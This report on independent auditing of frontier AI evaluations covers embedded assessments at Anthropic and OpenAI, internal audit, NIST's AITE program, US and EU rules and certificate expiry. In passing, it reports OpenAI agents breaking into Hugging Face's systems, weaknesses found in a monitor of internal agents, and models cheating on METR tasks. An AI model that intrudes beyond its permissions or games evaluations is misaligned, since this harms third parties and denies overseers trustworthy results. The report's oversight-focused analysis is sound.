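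Auditors working inside a company could see logs that it would never send out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two arrangements of this kind. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

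The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees doing similar work and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Their three priorities are how companies monitor internal agents, how they restrict those agents, and whether models behave as intended. They do not list the pipelines behind published scores, although an evaluator with this much access could easily examine them.

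### Internal audit and an assurance prototype

A company's own internal auditors can have even better access because they work inside the organization. They report to its board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible work of internal auditors at an AI developer into three levels. At the model level, they would check whether evaluations are valid. At the system level, they would examine logging and access controls, and at the governance level, who can approve a release.

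Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. They put the time between major model releases at about 110 days, so an auditor who examined one release a year would miss two or three others. Checks on logging would need repeating less often, and auditors with ordinary computing and security skills could do much of the work.

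Internal auditors are well placed to plant faults in a harness or trace a sample of scores back to the logs, because nothing confidential has to leave the company. However, the company employs them and may keep their reports private. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. This would help with expertise and independence, but the public would still need a published statement of what the auditors had tested.

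Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed procedure for outsiders in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group, a rubric for rating the work, and a report template. They use "assurance" to mean a review of both an AI system's results and the process behind them, a broader meaning than accountants give it.

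The team that designed the prototype tried it on a tool that tags documents for a large company and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, since the procedure worked in two very different organizations and found problems specific to each system. But the team ran both trials itself, and the experts judged how useful the procedure seemed but did not run further trials. Neither trial covered an evaluation pipeline, though the interviews could be adapted for one, for example by asking the engineers and their managers separately who approves changes to a grader.

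### Having a neutral body run the test

An outsider can run the test itself instead of checking a developer's work. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organizations supply nonpublic datasets, each with a task, and developers submit their models. NIST then tests every model on the same data with the same scoring and keeps the data in an isolated system so that nobody can train a model on it.

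NIST plans a public leaderboard that will show a measure of uncertainty with each score. The program is voluntary and began with three tests and results for one model. The first tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

With this arrangement, a developer can't choose a favorable harness or publish only the best of several runs. But everyone then depends on NIST's pipeline, where a faulty grader could distort every score on the leaderboard. Outsiders couldn't regrade the outputs without the secret answers. They also couldn't spot a bad answer key by reading the test items, as people did with SWE-bench Pro. In its road map, NIST promises to report scores and uncertainty but doesn't mention failed requests or an outside check of the scoring. The organizations that supplied the data could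 provide that check by regrading a sample, since they already know the answers.

### What the law requires

US lawmakers have begun to write rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and bills. The table compares the main US measures with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

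| Measure | When it applies | Main duty | Does it reach data handling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Signatories must run valid, reproducible evaluations and use outside evaluators in many cases | Yes, in general terms |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Audits begin in 2028 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year | Only where a duty under the law depends on it |
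| **California SB 813** | IVOs need state designation by 2028 | An IVO must show expertise, independence and documented methods | Possibly, through the IVO's methods |
| **California AB 1405** | 2029 | AI auditors must register with the state | No, it concerns who may audit |
| **New York RAISE Act** | January 1, 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | It is mainly a reporting duty |
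| **White House accord** | Signed September 29, 2026 | Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Possibly, but nobody can enforce it |

The EU code goes furthest. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is true of the test as run and is not caused by a fault in the method. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

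Internal validity is the most important requirement here. HAL's scores for the Generalist agent, for example, were reproducible but lacked internal validity. The code lets companies decide which controls will secure internal validity, and it contains no instruction to publish a graded fraction or test a harness with planted faults.

The code also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but regrading requires the outputs themselves. Signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five random samples would include at least one faulty output about 97% of the time if half of a test's outputs were faulty, but only about 10% of the time if 2% were. The office would also have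 to know how the grader had marked each output.

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires companies to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Companies are exempt if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Commitment 8 requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors could do this.

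The annual audit in Illinois covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", according to the text that Charnock and colleagues quote. One requirement is to publish a framework describing, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could check that the framework exists and that the company has met its other duties without reading the evaluation harness's logs. If the framework promised specific controls over evaluation data, the auditor would have much more to test.

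California's SB 813 creates a category of approved evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but doesn't require any developer to use one. Its effect on data handling will depend on how closely the state examines an applicant's "documented methods". If a general description is enough, an IVO could be approved without ever having tested its harness. Approval will give readers some reason to trust an IVO's scores if the state asks how it detects ungraded episodes.

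Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. Its terms are broader, and the phrase "internal controls" could include controls over evaluation pipelines. But the accord is voluntary, so the companies and their auditors will largely decide what the phrase covers.

Other measures are smaller or not yet law. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot program that can select up to five IVOs. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, licensed IVOs would assess large developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI systems or IVOs.

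### Payment, skills and criteria

Kalkar and colleagues describe two common arrangements for third-party evaluation, and both leave the developer largely in control. In the first, the developer pays for the evaluation, which creates a conflict of interest because an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. In the second, the developer gives an evaluator access but no payment, which leaves evaluators with little incentive to do the work and may still restrict what they can report.

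Auditors in other fields limit their dependence on any one client by tracking how much of their income it provides. Brundage and colleagues cite common benchmarks of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. These would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because even an auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

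An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An auditor would then no longer depend on a single company for its pay, but it would still depend on the industry, because the Forum's members are the companies under assessment. Someone else should therefore choose the auditors. Developers could also still control deadlines and access, including whether auditors get the outputs they need to regrade.

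A second objection is that qualified auditors are too scarce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys in which auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections, and notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests its drafters expected shortages. A strict requirement might also tempt companies to hire whoever is available.

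This objection is weaker for data handling than for judgments about danger. Very few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, but many software testers can check whether 200 episodes went into a grader and 200 marks came out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for separate parts of the work, and data handling would be a natural one. The auditors would still need legal protection and access to the logs.

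Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Without such criteria, a company could look for an auditor with easy standards, and two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors agree and creating a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work.

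Developers have begun to propose their own criteria. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which harness and budget they used, and how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks. Its example is METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, which fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. The list would be a useful basis for a certificate, but it has no item for episodes that never reached the grader.

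OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own agent software. The request is reasonable because a bare harness can make a model look weaker than it is. But evaluators should treat it as advice and choose their own methods. Otherwise, the developer helps set the conditions of its own audit.

Auditors can certify data handling alone without agreement on how to measure danger. They can check whether the counts reconcile, whether the harness detects planted faults, and whether independent graders agree with a random sample of marks. A standard-setter would have to choose tolerances for each check, which is a much smaller task than defining a safe model.

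### When a certificate should expire

AI companies change their models often, and a certificate can remain on a website long after the company has replaced the version it covered. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version, use and set of conditions, and require a new review when the developer updates the model. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", which would lapse automatically after a material change. Companies would have to report such changes, and auditors would monitor for them.

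Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every small update cancels a certificate, companies will spend their time renewing certificates or stop seeking them. If only large updates do, a small one may break something that nobody is monitoring. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on which changes should count.

How long a certificate stays valid should depend on what it covers. A certificate for one past score doesn't need to expire when the developer releases a new model, as long as it names the old version and nobody uses it to support claims about the new one. It should become invalid if someone finds a fault in the grader or the test items.

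A pipeline certificate should expire when the code changes in a way that could affect scores. An unchanged pipeline can also fail on a new model, as SecEval's did on GPT-5.4. The certificate should therefore require a short test with each new model, where a person reads some of the raw replies and checks that the grader marks them correctly.
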